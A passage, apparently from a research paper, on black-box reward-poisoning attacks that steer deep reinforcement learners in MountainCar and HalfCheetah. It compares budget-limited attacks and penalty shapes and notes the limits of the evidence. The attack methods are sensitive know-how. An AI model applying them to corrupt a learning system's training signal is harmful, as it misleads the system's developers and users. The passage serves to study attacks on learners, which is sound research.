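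They also tested attackers who had to stop once C reached a fixed limit, with B set to 3 for MountainCar and 50 for HalfCheetah. These individual changes are large. In MountainCar, a change of 3 is three times the size of the usual reward of −1 per step.

Even so, the attack often kept working after its budget ran out, because by then the learner rarely took off-target actions and was slow to collect the unaltered rewards that would correct its mistake. A rival attack that also raised the rewards for target actions spent some of its budget on every step, so it ran out early, and the learner then received many unaltered rewards that contradicted what it had learned. For HalfCheetah, a flat penalty on all actions outside a small region around the target also did worse than a penalty that increases with distance. The flat penalty doesn't indicate which way to adjust until the learner happens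 to enter the region.

These experiments show that black-box attacks can steer deep learners in settings where nobody has proved a regret bound, but they don't guarantee success with another network, task or random seed. Ten successes in ten runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an attack that fails a quarter of the time. A failed attack doesn't prove that a learner is safe either, because a larger B could steer the same learner on the same task where a small B had left its behaviour almost unchanged.
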